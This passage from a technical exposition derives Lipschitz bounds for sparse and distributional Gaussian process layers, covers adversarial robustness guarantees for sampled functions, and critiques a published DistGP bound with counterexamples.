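Even when S is small, c can exceed 1. For example, with σ = ℓ = 1, inducing points at 0 and 0.1, and independent posterior uncertainties with variance 0.01, the posterior standard deviation at each point is 0.1, compared with 1 under the prior. But the two values are almost equal under the prior, so their difference has a prior variance of only 0.01. Its posterior variance is 0.02, which gives c = 1.42. Computing c takes one eigenvalue calculation on an M × M matrix, which is fast enough to do for every trained layer.

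Cheng and Boots (2017), in *Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Models with Linear Complexity*, provide another way to derive the constant c. They write the posterior covariance of f(x) and f(x′) as the inner product of φ_x with Σφ_x′, where the operator Σ is the identity plus a correction that acts only on the span of the inducing bumps. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is c². Their model also lets the mean and the covariance use different sets of inducing points, in which case the norm √(mᵀK⁻¹m) depends on the mean's set and c depends on the covariance's set.

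### Published versions of the bound

For exact GP regression, where c = 1, Lemma 12 of *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) proves the bound: the posterior standard deviation changes by at most d_k(x, x′), whatever the training data. The proof writes the standard deviation as a weighted length of φ_x and shows that a vector's weighted length never exceeds its ordinary length.

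The paper needed such a result to bound regret, the reward a learning agent loses compared with the best policy. Existing Lipschitz constants for the standard deviation grew with the number of observations, which would have made the regret bound meaningless.

Fiedler gives a more general bound in Proposition 3.2. For any kernel, √k(x, x) changes between two inputs by at most their distance in that kernel's metric. Applied to a layer's posterior covariance, this bound holds for any S, but it uses the posterior metric. The factor c converts that metric to the prior metric d_k, and so relates the bound to the lengthscale.

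### One noise-free inducing point

The bound can't be improved without using more information about the layer. Put one inducing point at 0 with σ = ℓ = 1 and S = 0. Then c = 1 and

s(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²))

Near 0 the standard deviation behaves like |x|. At x = 0.1 it is 0.0998, and the bound on its change from x = 0 is 0.1. Its slope at the inducing point is 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the layer attains the constant σ/ℓ.

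Uncertainty at the inducing point removes this sharp corner. With S = 0.1, as in the earlier one-point layer, the standard deviation starts at 0.32 instead of 0, and its steepest slope is 0.64, at about x = 0.46. The bound is still 1 because c does not fall below 1 as S grows from zero towards K.

In the noise-free case, the variance is 1 − exp(−x²), which is flat at the inducing point x = 0 and has a maximum slope of 0.86. The standard deviation s changes fastest near that point, so the slope of the variance understates how sensitive the layer is to small input changes there. The slope of s matters for the next layer because the sampler multiplies ε by s.

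### Why bounding the variance first gives a weak result

A bound on the variance does imply a bound on the standard deviation, since

|s(x) − s(x′)|² ≤ |s(x) − s(x′)| (s(x) + s(x′)) = |v(x) − v(x′)|

If the variance has Lipschitz constant L_v, then the standard deviation s changes by at most √(L_v ‖x − x′‖). In the noise-free example, this bound is 0.093 for an input change of 0.01, while the direct, linear bound is 0.01. For an input change of 0.0001, the two bounds are 0.0093 and 0.0001, so the square-root bound becomes looser relative to the linear one as the input change shrinks.

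Lederer and colleagues take this route: they bound the difference of the variances and then take the square root. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* makes the same conversion. The constant itself is also large. In the form that *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* quotes, for N observations, the variance changes per unit of distance by at most

2L_k (1 + N ‖(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹‖ max k)

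where L_k is the steepest slope of the kernel, K is the kernel matrix on the training inputs and max k is the largest kernel value. With σ = ℓ = σ_n = 1 and 100 closely spaced observations, this is about 123. Taking the square root for an input change of 0.01 permits the standard deviation to change by 1.1, although it can never leave the range from 0 to 1.

Multiplying instead of taking roots gives a much better constant for the variance. Since s never exceeds cσ, the direct bound implies

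|v(x) − v(x′)| ≤ 2c²σ d_k(x, x′) ≤ (2c²σ²/ℓ) ‖x − x′‖

In the example with 100 observations the constant is 2, and it stays at 2 however many observations arrive. (Lemma 13 of *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* is this result for exact regression, but its statement prints the standard deviation where its proof bounds the variance.)

*Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d_k(x, x′) to derive a square-root bound and a linear one. Lemma 2 assumes only that the kernel is Lipschitz, which gives d_k ≤ √(2L_k ‖x − x′‖). This bound does not depend on the number of observations, but it grows with the square root of the distance between inputs. Corollary 1 gets a linear bound for kernels that depend only on x − x′ by using the steepest slope of d_k as the Lipschitz constant.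 For the squared-exponential kernel, the slope is largest as the distance goes to zero, where it equals σ/ℓ.

For some kernels, no argument can remove the square root. With one noise-free inducing point and the Matérn-1/2 kernel, the standard deviation at distance r is

s = σ√(1 − exp(−2r/ℓ))

which is about σ√(2r/ℓ) for small r, so its slope at the inducing point is infinite. The mean of a Matérn-1/2 layer always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its standard deviation need not have one. Uncertainty at the inducing point makes the slope finite again: it is 2.8 for σ = ℓ = 1 and S = 0.1. For Matérn kernels with ν above 1, the constant is finite for every S, namely cσ/ℓ multiplied by the factor √(ν/(ν−1)) from the bound on the mean.

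### The whole output distribution

The mean and the standard deviation together determine the Gaussian at each input. Their squared changes add up to W2², and each change is at most a constant times d_k. Adding the squares gives, for one output and the squared-exponential kernel,

W2 ≤ (σ/ℓ) √(mᵀK⁻¹m + c²) ‖x − x′‖

In the antisymmetric example, with σ = ℓ = 1, inducing points at 0 and 1 and m = (1, −1), the squared norm mᵀK⁻¹m is 5.08. With c = 1, the constant is √6.08 = 2.47, compared with 2.25 for the mean alone. The standard deviation adds little here because the mean is steep, but it accounts for most of the constant when a layer's mean is nearly flat.

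The training objective limits this quantity too. The KL term contains λ − 1 − log λ for every eigenvalue λ of K⁻¹S, and these are also the eigenvalues of K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2). It follows that

mᵀK⁻¹m + c² ≤ 2 KL + 1 + log c²

When c = 1, the layer's output distribution therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most (σ/ℓ)√(2 KL + 1). In the one-point layer with m = 2 and S = 0.1, this bound is 2.53, the direct formula gives √5 ≈ 2.24, and the true constant is 1.29.

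Part of the gap comes from adding two worst cases that can't occur together. The mean responds only to the part of φ_x − φ_x′ that lies in the span of the inducing bumps. With S = 0, the standard deviation responds only to the part orthogonal to that span. Bounding the two parts jointly replaces mᵀK⁻¹m + c² by

max(1, λ_max(K^(−1/2) (S + mmᵀ) K^(−1/2)))

which is never larger. For the antisymmetric example with S = 0, the constant falls from 2.47 to 2.25, and the steepest true rate of change in W2 is 2.24, halfway between the points. If S = K, the refined formula gives 2.47 again.

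Even the refined bound can be far too pessimistic. A layer with m = 0 and S = K has learned nothing, and its output is the same Gaussian at every input. The true constant is therefore 0, but both formulas give σ/ℓ. The bounds become loose in the first step of the derivation because the vectors Aφ_x and Aφ_x′ can have equal length but point in different directions.

If the layer has a linear mean function xW, W affects only the mean's Lipschitz constant. The standard deviation does not depend on W, so its constant stays at cσ/ℓ. The combined constant is, as before, the square root of the sum of the two squared constants.

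### Several outputs

For a layer with independent outputs, W2² is the sum of the squared changes over all the outputs. If output p has constant L_p, the whole layer therefore has constant

√(L₁² + L₂² + … + L_P²)

A layer with ten outputs, each a copy of the antisymmetric example with c = 1, has a Lipschitz bound of √10 × 2.47 = 7.8. An input change of 0.1 could then move the output distribution by up to 0.78 in W2.

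If the outputs share their kernel and inducing points, the matrix G of the numbers m_pᵀK⁻¹m_q gives a smaller constant for the means, and the joint constant becomes

(σ/ℓ) √(λ_max(G) + Σ c_p²)

For ten identical outputs this is again 7.8. For ten outputs with the same norms but mutually orthogonal mean functions, which requires at least ten inducing points, it is √(5.08 + 10) = 3.9. The contribution of the standard deviations does not shrink in the same way. Outputs with the same S have the same standard deviation at every input, so the joint change in their standard deviations grows like √P. In a layer with 100 outputs and c = 1, the standard deviations alone contribute 10σ/ℓ to the bound.

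### Levelling off far from the inducing points

Every constant so far holds for all pairs of inputs, and d_k depends only on the distance between them. But far from every inducing point, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to σ, so neither can change much there. The table shows the slopes in the one-point layer with m = 2 and S = 0.1, whose global bound is 2.24.

| Distance from the inducing point | Slope of the mean (size) | Slope of the standard deviation |
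|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.00033 |
| 5 | 0.000037 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The standard deviation levels off faster because the variance contains products of two kernel values, while the mean contains single ones.

A local bound captures this. Consider a ball in which every point lies at a distance of at least R from all the inducing points, with R ≥ ℓ. The local version of the coefficient bound then limits the slope of the mean to

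(σ²R/ℓ²) exp(−R²/(2ℓ²)) Σ|αᵢ|

where α = K⁻¹m. For the standard deviation, let B = K⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹ and let s_min be the smallest standard deviation in the ball. Differentiating the variance formula and dividing by 2s gives a slope of at most

(σ⁴R/ℓ²) exp(−R²/ℓ²) Σ|B_ij| / s_min

Both expressions go to zero as R grows, because s_min approaches σ. The local constant for W2 also goes to zero. When inducing points nearly coincide, the sums Σ|αᵢ| and Σ|B_ij| can be very large, so R must be correspondingly larger before the bounds become useful.

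Predictions far from the inducing points are therefore very stable, but only because the layer returns its prior there. Two inputs in this region can be many lengthscales apart and still produce almost the same output distribution, so a later layer that receives only these distributions can barely distinguish the inputs.

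## Why a sampled function can change faster than the average one

A function drawn from a layer can change where the layer's average prediction hardly does, and the norm bound does not limit these changes. Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel*, note that draws generally lie outside the RKHS, and for the squared-exponential kernel their RKHS norm is infinite. The Lipschitz constant of a sampled function is therefore random, since each draw has its own.

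### The gradient of a drawn function

Let f be a draw from the zero-mean squared-exponential prior. For two inputs fixed in advance, a distance r apart,

E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] = d_k(x, x′)² ≤ σ²r²/ℓ²

so f typically changes by at most σ/ℓ per unit of distance. An attacker, however, chooses x′ after seeing f and moves in the direction in which f is steepest. The slope in that direction is the length of the gradient.

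Theorem 7 of Da Costa and colleagues gives the distribution of the gradient's entries. If the kernel is smooth enough, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is also a GP, with kernel ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂x′ᵢ. For the squared-exponential kernel, this equals σ²/ℓ² at x = x′. Adding up the d variances gives

E‖∇f(x)‖² = dσ²/ℓ²

The worst direction is therefore about √d times as steep as a fixed one, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image. The gradient's entries at any one input are independent, so its length varies little from draw to draw. With σ = ℓ = 1 and d = 784, the length is almost always between 26 and 30.

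With these values, a step of 0.1 in a fixed direction typically changes f by 0.1, and the probability of a change of 1 or more is about 10⁻²³. A step of 0.1 along the gradient changes f by about 2.8. Someone could try a billion random perturbations of this size without finding one that changes f by 1, even though such perturbations exist for almost every sampled function.

Adversarial inputs can exist even when outputs are similar on average, because the average is taken over sampled functions at one fixed pair of inputs, while an attacker searches over the inputs of a single sampled function. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* illustrates this with ten independent outputs, each of which stays below a safety threshold with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten stay below it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20.

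The factor √d is a ratio of slopes in two directions, so a large √d does not by itself make a function steep. If the lengthscale also grows like √d, the gradient's typical length stays the same as d increases, and the slope in any fixed direction shrinks. When each input has its own lengthscale ℓᵢ, the expected squared gradient length is σ²Σ1/ℓᵢ². In the earlier example of 100 inputs, one with lengthscale 0.5 and 99 with lengthscale 10, the gradient's root-mean-square length is 2.23σ. The slope along the sensitive input alone is typically 2σ, so an attacker gains little by changing the others.

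Steep sampled functions matter most when a system predicts with a single sample. Predicting with the mean avoids them because the random slopes cancel in the average. But if the prior is correct, the true function is itself a sample from it, so a small change to the input can change the correct output while hardly changing the predicted mean.

### When a draw has a Lipschitz constant at all

A function drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel has a continuous gradient, so the gradient's length has a maximum on any closed, bounded region. Every such function therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant there.

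Over an unbounded domain, no finite constant exists. Slopes at inputs many lengthscales apart are almost independent Gaussians, and among infinitely many of them some will exceed any given L. In one dimension, Rice's formula for the average number of times a GP crosses a level shows how often this happens. The size of the slope rises above L about

(0.55/ℓ) exp(−L²ℓ²/(2σ²))

times per unit of distance. With σ = ℓ = 1, a slope steeper than 3 occurs about once every 160 lengthscales, and one steeper than 5 about once every 490,000. Conditioning on data does not help, because a posterior draw behaves like a prior draw far from the data.

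For Matérn kernels, whether sampled functions are Lipschitz depends on ν. Da Costa and colleagues prove that draws with ν = 3/2 are once continuously differentiable, so they too are Lipschitz on closed, bounded regions. Their expected squared gradient length is 3dσ²/ℓ².

Matérn-1/2 draws are never Lipschitz, even on a short interval. Over a small distance r, a draw typically changes by σ√(2r/ℓ), so with σ = ℓ = 1 its average slope is typically 14 over a distance of 0.01 and 141 over a distance of 0.0001. The slope grows without limit as r shrinks, which can't happen with a Lipschitz function.

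Such draws do satisfy a weaker condition, called a Hölder condition. On a bounded region, f changes by at most a random constant times r^a between inputs a distance r apart, for any a below 1/2. *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) proves a version of this result that explicitly controls the random constant. *Pseudo-Differential Operators and Generalized Random Fields over Tori* (2025) shows that Matérn draws on periodic domains are as smooth as those on ordinary space.

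### Bounding the largest value of a Gaussian process

Finding a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability requires bounding the maximum of a random function over infinitely many inputs. The usual method first bounds the expected maximum, then the deviations above it.

If N Gaussian variables have mean zero and standard deviation at most s, their expected maximum is at most s√(2 log N). A GP has infinitely many values, but values at nearby inputs are almost equal, so a finite number of representative inputs captures most of the variation. Dudley's entropy integral adds up the contributions from finer and finer sets of representatives. For a zero-mean GP g on a region T, one form of it is

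E[max g] ≤ 12 ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε, from ε = 0 to half the diameter of T

Here N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover T, and the GP's kernel metric defines both the balls and the diameter.

The Borell–TIS inequality then limits how far the maximum can exceed its expected value:

P(max g ≥ E[max g] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2s²))

where s² is the largest variance of g at any single input in T. The dimension and the size of the region enter only through E[max g] and s.

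Lederer and colleagues apply both results to the partial derivatives of a draw from the prior. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds each derivative and its negative, which makes 2d maxima, and allows each a failure probability of p/(2d). For the squared-exponential kernel with one lengthscale, each derivative is then at most

(σ/ℓ)√(2 log(2d/p)) + 12√(6d) max(σ/ℓ, √(r L′))

in size throughout the region, with total failure probability p. Here r is the largest distance within the region and L′ = 1.38σ²/ℓ³ is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative's kernel. Multiplying by √d gives a Lipschitz constant for f.

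For an interval ten lengthscales long, with σ = ℓ = 1 and p = 0.01, the constant is 112. The Borell–TIS term contributes 3.3 of this, and the entropy-integral term contributes the rest. Rice's formula gives a much smaller constant, 3.6, for the same interval and failure probability. For 784 input dimensions, Theorem 3.2 gives about 23,000 even for a region only half a lengthscale across, although the gradient at any one point has a length of about 28.

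Lederer and colleagues also found the bound loose in a two-dimensional test. Their function, 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), is never steeper than 1.03, and they report that the theorem's constant was 10 to 100 times too large. They also criticise an earlier method that used only the slope of the posterior mean, because it underestimates how steep sampled functions are.

Theorem 3.2 requires a kernel with continuous derivatives up to fourth order. This rules out the Matérn-3/2 kernel, although functions sampled from a Gaussian process with this kernel are Lipschitz on closed, bounded regions. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* also derives a probabilistic Lipschitz constant from the prior, for use in an error bound.

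### A guarantee around one input

A robustness guarantee for one test input x* does not need a Lipschitz constant for the whole region. It is enough to bound how far a draw can move from its value at x*. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* defines two probabilities for a posterior draw f, a region T around x* and a threshold δ:

P₁ = probability that f(x*) − f(x′) > δ for some x′ in T

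P₂ = probability that ‖f(x*) − f(x′)‖ > δ for some x′ in T

P₁ covers only decreases in a single output, such as a drop in the score of the correct class, while P₂ covers changes in either direction across all outputs together.

The bound on P₁ starts from the difference g(x) = f(x*) − f(x), which is also a GP. Its mean can use up part of the threshold, so the proof subtracts the largest drop of the posterior mean within T. It then subtracts the entropy-integral bound for the random part of g. For a cube with side D in d dimensions, the covering number is at most (1 + √d κD/ε)^d, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel metric. What remains of the threshold is

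η = δ − (largest drop of the mean) − 12 ∫ √(d log(1 + √d κD/ε)) dε

with the same limits of integration as before. If η is positive, the Borell–TIS inequality gives

P₁ ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ))

where ξ is the largest variance of g in T. For P₂ with n outputs, the proof gives each output an nth of the threshold left after subtracting the largest change of the mean vector, and adds up the probabilities for both signs.

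The algorithm must still bound the mean and ξ over the whole cube. To bound the mean, it encloses each kernel value between two simple functions, passes these through the formula for the mean, and splits the cube into smaller pieces to tighten the result. In the worst case, the computation needed for this splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The algorithm bounds ξ by solving a convex quadratic problem and uses the prior for κ, which gives σ/ℓ for the squared-exponential kernel.

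The bound is loose for a prior draw in one dimension with σ = ℓ = 1 and x′ within 0.1 of x*. The expected maximum of g is about 0.08, but the entropy integral gives 1.62, which is about 20 times too large. Certifying a failure probability of 1% with the bound requires δ = 1.92, although the true value is about 0.26. For small cubes, the entropy integral overestimates the expected maximum by the same factor in every dimension.

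The paper's supplement mistakenly bounds the diameter of T in the kernel metric by 2ξ. Because ξ is a variance, the paper's definitions give 2√ξ instead. In the one-dimensional example, the printed formula would reduce the entropy term from 1.62 to 0.24. Whenever ξ is below 1, a bound computed with the printed formula can be smaller than the proof justifies.

The regression example uses 128 two-dimensional inputs and labels from a noisy quadratic polynomial. The researchers compared a test point at the origin, where the mean and variance are nearly flat, with one at (3, 3), where the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. They let each coordinate vary by 0.1 and considered thresholds from 0 to 0.2. The bounds on P₁ and P₂ were consistently higher at (3, 3). They also estimated both probabilities by drawing 10,000 functions and evaluating them at 2,025 grid points around each test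 point. The estimates were closer to the bounds at the origin than at (3, 3). Sampling on a grid can only underestimate the true probabilities, because it misses peaks between grid points.

### The MNIST experiment

The same paper applies the bound to handwritten digits, using a known link between neural networks and GPs. The output of a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights tends to a GP as its hidden layers become wider. For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, a recursive formula gives the GP's kernel one layer at a time. The results are exact for this GP but approximate for a network of finite width.

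The researchers treated classification as regression on the class labels. Accuracy on the full MNIST test set ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. Most of the analysis used 1,000 training images and the kernel of a network with two hidden layers. To keep the problem small, they perturbed only one patch of an image at a time. They used SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to select up to five patches in each of three test images, 14 in total. Every pixel in a patch could change by up to 0.05 or 0.15.

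At a perturbation size of 0.05, most patches had similar bounds on P₁, the probability that the correct class's score can drop by more than δ. At 0.15, the bound almost doubled for some patches and hardly changed for others. The ranking of patches also changed between the two sizes, so results at one size do not reliably predict results at another. The researchers found no clear relationship between the importance that SIFT assigned to a patch and the patch's robustness.

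The experiment is limited evidence about robustness because it covers three images, and a drop in one score need not change the predicted class. The reported numbers are upper bounds, so a difference between two patches may partly reflect how loose each bound is. The researchers could not check the bounds by sampling, as they had in the regression example, because the images have too many pixels.

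They also tested a common defence, which rejects inputs with high predictive variance. For one patch in each image, they divided the largest variance within the perturbed region by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose consistently as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, which would make perturbed images easier to detect. The ratio fell rapidly and then levelled off as the kernel went from 1 layer to 10, which suggests the defence works less well for deeper architectures.

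### What conditioning on data changes

Conditioning on data never increases the typical random change between two inputs. In exact GP regression, it subtracts a non-negative quantity from the squared kernel metric. In a sparse layer, the posterior metric is at most c d_k, where c ≥ 1 is the factor from the bound on the standard deviation. Adding the change in the mean gives, for two fixed inputs,

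root-mean-square change of a draw ≤ (σ/ℓ) √(mᵀK⁻¹m + c²) ‖x − x′‖

This is the constant derived for W2, so for a fixed pair of inputs the same formula applies to both the predictive distributions and the drawn functions. It no longer applies if an attacker chooses x′ after seeing the drawn function.

The √d factor also survives conditioning when there are fewer inducing points than input dimensions. At any input x, M inducing values provide information about the slope in at most M directions. In every perpendicular direction, the slope keeps its prior variance σ²/ℓ². For a posterior draw it follows that

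E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ (d − M)σ²/ℓ²

With 784 pixels and 100 inducing points, the gradient's root-mean-square length is still at least 26σ/ℓ, compared with 28σ/ℓ under the prior.

With a squared-exponential kernel, the inducing points provide information about the slope at x only along the directions from x to the inducing inputs. If a border pixel is black in x and in all inducing images, they provide no information about the slope along that pixel, however many inducing points there are. If the pixel is also black in every training image, the pixel's lengthscale can't be learned from the data either, because it affects none of the kernel values used in training. An attacker who changes such pixels exploits slopes that come entirely from the prior.

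De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, give a more general reason why data need not make draws less steep. Suppose the true function is a draw from the prior, and a classifier is a draw from the posterior given that function's values at the training inputs. Averaged over all true functions, the classifier has exactly the same distribution as a prior draw. Data reduce the random part of its slope, but the slope of the posterior mean offsets this reduction on average. Individual data sets can still make draws steeper or flatter than prior draws.

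### Wide random networks

De Palma and colleagues use the entropy integral and the Borell–TIS inequality to bound the distance from an input x₀ to the nearest decision boundary, where a sampled function changes sign. They assume that the function's standard deviation at x is at least C‖x‖ and that the kernel metric grows by at most BC per unit of distance, for some constants B and C. The GP limits of wide random ReLU networks meet these conditions, but the squared-exponential kernel does not, because its variance stays constant as ‖x‖ grows.

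For n inputs of ordinary size, a step in a fixed direction can have length of order √n before it is likely to cross a boundary. In the worst direction, the guarantee covers Euclidean distances only up to order 1, apart from logarithmic factors. These distances differ by a factor of √n, as do a sampled function's slopes in the fixed and worst directions.

The constants in the guarantee are again loose. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs and a failure probability of 1%, the guaranteed distance is 0.6% of ‖x₀‖ in a fixed direction and 0.00035% of ‖x₀‖ in the worst direction. These distances differ by a factor of about 1,800 instead of 28, and the researchers acknowledge that the worst-case constant is not sharp.

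Their experiments support the predicted growth with dimension. For each input size n, they attacked 200 random networks at 10 inputs each. The median Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example stayed roughly constant as n grew, while the inputs' length grew like √n.

They also trained networks with gradient descent on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST test images, the adversarial distances stayed close to those of random networks. On CIFAR10, the distances fell by about half an order of magnitude, possibly because these networks overfitted. Their accuracy was 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. A guarantee for draws from the prior can therefore be too optimistic for a trained network.

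## The published bound for layers that take distributions as inputs

An ordinary DGP passes samples from one layer to the next, so each layer receives points. A distributional GP layer (DistGP) instead receives a Gaussian, given as a mean and a standard deviation for each channel. In *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels* (2020), Popescu, Sharp and colleagues stacked these layers, and they report that earlier researchers had used Wasserstein-2 kernels only in single-layer GPs. In *Distributional Gaussian Process Layers for Outlier Detection in Image Segmentation* (2021), they built the layer into a convolutional network for brain scans and stated two Lipschitz bounds, one for the GP and one for the convolution in front of it. The extended version by Popescu and colleagues (2022) contains both propositions, with proofs in an appendix.

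### A kernel on distributions

The DistGP kernel compares two Gaussian inputs P and Q by their W2 distance:

k(P, Q) = σ² exp(−W2(P, Q)² / (2ℓ²))

Each inducing point is now a Gaussian too, with its own mean and variance. An input can therefore be far from an inducing point because their means or their variances differ. One layer marks an outlier by giving it a high variance, and the design is meant to keep that input recognisable as an outlier in the next layer.

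Suppose the one-point layer from the earlier sections, with σ = ℓ = 1, m = 2 and S = 0.1, has an inducing distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0. An input with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8 is at distance √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 from that distribution. The DistGP layer therefore returns a mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.82, the same values as the ordinary layer at x = 1.

Drawing samples from the same input and passing them through the ordinary layer gives an average of 1.40 instead. So a DistGP layer is a different model from a sampled DGP layer, not a faster way to compute the same thing. In a stack of DistGP layers, every layer except the last deterministically turns one set of means and variances into another.

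### The convolution in front of the GP

A convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. In the network for brain scans, each filter covers a patch of 5×5×5 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in two channels, or 250 values. Twelve filters turn each patch into twelve numbers. A GP then maps these numbers back to two channels, replacing the fixed activation function of an ordinary neural network.

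This split keeps the GP small. Earlier convolutional GPs compared whole patches with the inducing points, so each inducing point needed as many entries as a patch. Here the inducing distributions have only twelve dimensions. The first layer is an exception because it applies an ordinary GP directly to patches of the scan.

Because the hidden values are Gaussians, the convolution has to transform variances as well as means. For a filter with weights A₁, …, A_C it computes

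mean: Σ Aᵢmᵢ

variance: Σ Aᵢ²sᵢ²

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the means and standard deviations in the patch. The second formula is the variance of a weighted sum of independent variables. Values at neighbouring voxels are not independent if they come from the same random function. Suppose two neighbouring positions hold identical inputs. Any function drawn from the GP gives them the same value, so the average of the two outputs has variance s². The formula gives s²/2. The network's variances can therefore be too small where a scan is smooth, whatever the Lipschitz constant is.

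### What the first proposition claims

Let F be the GP part of the layer. Popescu and colleagues claim that

W2(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ L W2(P, Q)

L = (4σ²/l)² [ ‖K⁻¹m‖² + ‖K⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹‖ ]

whenever Q lies in a ring, or annulus, around P:

0.125 ≤ W2(P, Q)/l² ≤ 1

In the published bound, l equals √2 ℓ, so the factor in front of the bracket is 8σ⁴/ℓ². The first term in the bracket is the sum of the squared weights of the bumps that make up the mean. The second term is the spectral norm of the matrix that determines how the variance falls below σ².

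This claim can be read as a bound on W2 or on its square. The main text defines W2 with a square root, but the proofs section uses "Wasserstein-2 distance" for the squared formula ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖s₁ − s₂‖², and the proof bounds squared distances throughout.

Without squares, the claim is false. The one-point layer with σ = ℓ = 1 and S = K is a counterexample when m is small. Its standard deviation is the same everywhere, and the second term of L is zero, so L = 8m². Moving the input from the inducing distribution to a distance of 1, well inside the annulus, changes the mean from m to 0.607m. For m = 2, the change is 0.79 and the claimed bound is 32, but for m = 0.01, the change is 0.0039 and the claimed bound is only 0.0008. The claim also fails for any other layer with S = K whose mean is not constant on the annulus, once m is scaled down enough, because multiplying m by a small factor shrinks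 the output change by that factor and L by its square.

With squared distances on both sides, the example gives 0.155m² ≤ 8m², which is true for every m. The charitable reading is therefore that L applies to squared distances, which makes the usual Lipschitz constant √L. The rest of this discussion uses that reading.

### The excluded small changes

Read with squares and converted to ℓ, the annulus condition is

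0.5ℓ ≤ W2(P, Q) ≤ 1.41ℓ

The proposition therefore covers only changes between 0.5 and about 1.5 lengthscales, so it does not apply to a change of 0.1 lengthscales.

That is a serious restriction, because a bound on larger changes does not imply one on smaller changes. For example, suppose a function jumps from 0 to 1 at a single input. Its values at any two inputs at least ℓ/2 apart differ by at most 2/ℓ times the distance between them, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on every annulus of this kind. But two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close and still give 0 and 1.

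The condition comes from one wasteful step in the proof. Write t for W2(P, Q)²/l². With P placed on a single inducing distribution, the kernel value changes by σ²(1 − e^(−t)) as the input moves from P to Q. The proof bounds this as follows:

σ²(1 − e^(−t)) ≤ σ²e^t ≤ σ²(1 + 2t)

Both inequalities are correct for t between 0 and 1, but the first discards the cancellation that makes the change small. When t is zero, the kernel value has not changed, but the bound is still σ². At t = 0.125, the inner edge of the annulus, the change is 0.12σ² and the bound is 1.25σ².

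To reach a Lipschitz constant, the proof then needs the square of this bound to be proportional to t. It uses

σ⁴(1 + 2t)² ≤ 16σ⁴t

which fails near zero, where the left side is σ⁴ and the right side vanishes. The inequality becomes true at t = 0.086, so requiring t ≥ 0.125 is enough. (The paper's expansion of the square prints 1 where the middle coefficient should be 4, which does no harm to the result.)

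The layer does not require the annulus. Since 1 − e^(−t) is at most t and at most 1, its square is at most t for every t ≥ 0. Using this inequality replaces 16σ⁴t with σ⁴t and removes both limits on the distance.

### One inducing point in place of many

The same step has another problem, which removing the annulus does not fix. The proof replaces the set of inducing distributions with a single distribution, described there as a sufficient statistic, and assumes that P equals this distribution because P lies where data are dense.

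The kernel peaks at an inducing distribution, where its slope is zero, so moving the input a short distance from there changes the kernel value only in proportion to the square of the distance. Most inputs to a hidden layer will lie away from the peak, where the slope is not zero and the change is proportional to the distance, so a proof about P at the peak does not cover them.

For a single inducing distribution, the factor of 16 happens to be large enough to make up for the omission. The steepest slope of a bump is 0.61σ²/ℓ, so wherever P lies, the squared change of the kernel value is at most 0.74σ⁴t. With M inducing distributions, the squared changes add up to at most 0.74Mσ⁴t. This limit exceeds 16σ⁴t once M reaches 22, and the network for brain scans uses 250 inducing distributions.

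The sum can become that large. In the one-point layer with σ = ℓ = 1, m = 2 and S = K, the mean is a single bump, 2 exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the inducing distribution. If we replace the inducing distribution with 250 almost identical ones, each with a weight of 0.008, their small bumps add up to practically the same mean, whose steepest slope is 1.21. But the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 250 × 0.008² = 0.016, so √L falls from 5.66 to 0.36, well below that slope.

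The annulus does not exclude this counterexample. When the input moves from distance 0.76 to 1.26, a change of half a lengthscale, the mean drops by 0.59, while the published constant allows 0.18. Within the annulus, 23 nearly coincident inducing distributions with equal weights are enough to violate the squared claim.

Such a layer is artificial, since training seldom puts 250 inducing points in one place. The example still rules out a proof of the bound for arbitrary trained layers, and it shows why the published constant can be wrong. The expression ‖K⁻¹m‖² sums the squared weights but ignores the overlap between bumps, so it is too small when overlapping bumps have weights of the same sign and far too large when the signs are opposite.

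### The variance step

The second half of the proof deals with the standard deviation. It starts with the inequality |s − s′|² ≤ |v − v′|, which is correct, and then bounds the difference of the variances by

‖Δk‖² ‖K⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹‖

where Δk is the change in the vector of kernel values. The proof attributes this to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but the variance does not change in this way. Writing B for K⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹, the variance is σ² − kᵀBk, so the difference between two inputs with kernel vectors k and k′ is

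v − v′ = −(k − k′)ᵀ B (k + k′)

This contains the change k − k′ once, multiplied by a sum that need not be small. The proof's expression contains the change squared, which is much smaller when the inputs are close. For one noise-free inducing distribution with σ = ℓ = 1, moving from the inducing distribution to a distance of 1 from it changes the variance by 0.63, but the proof's expression gives 0.15.

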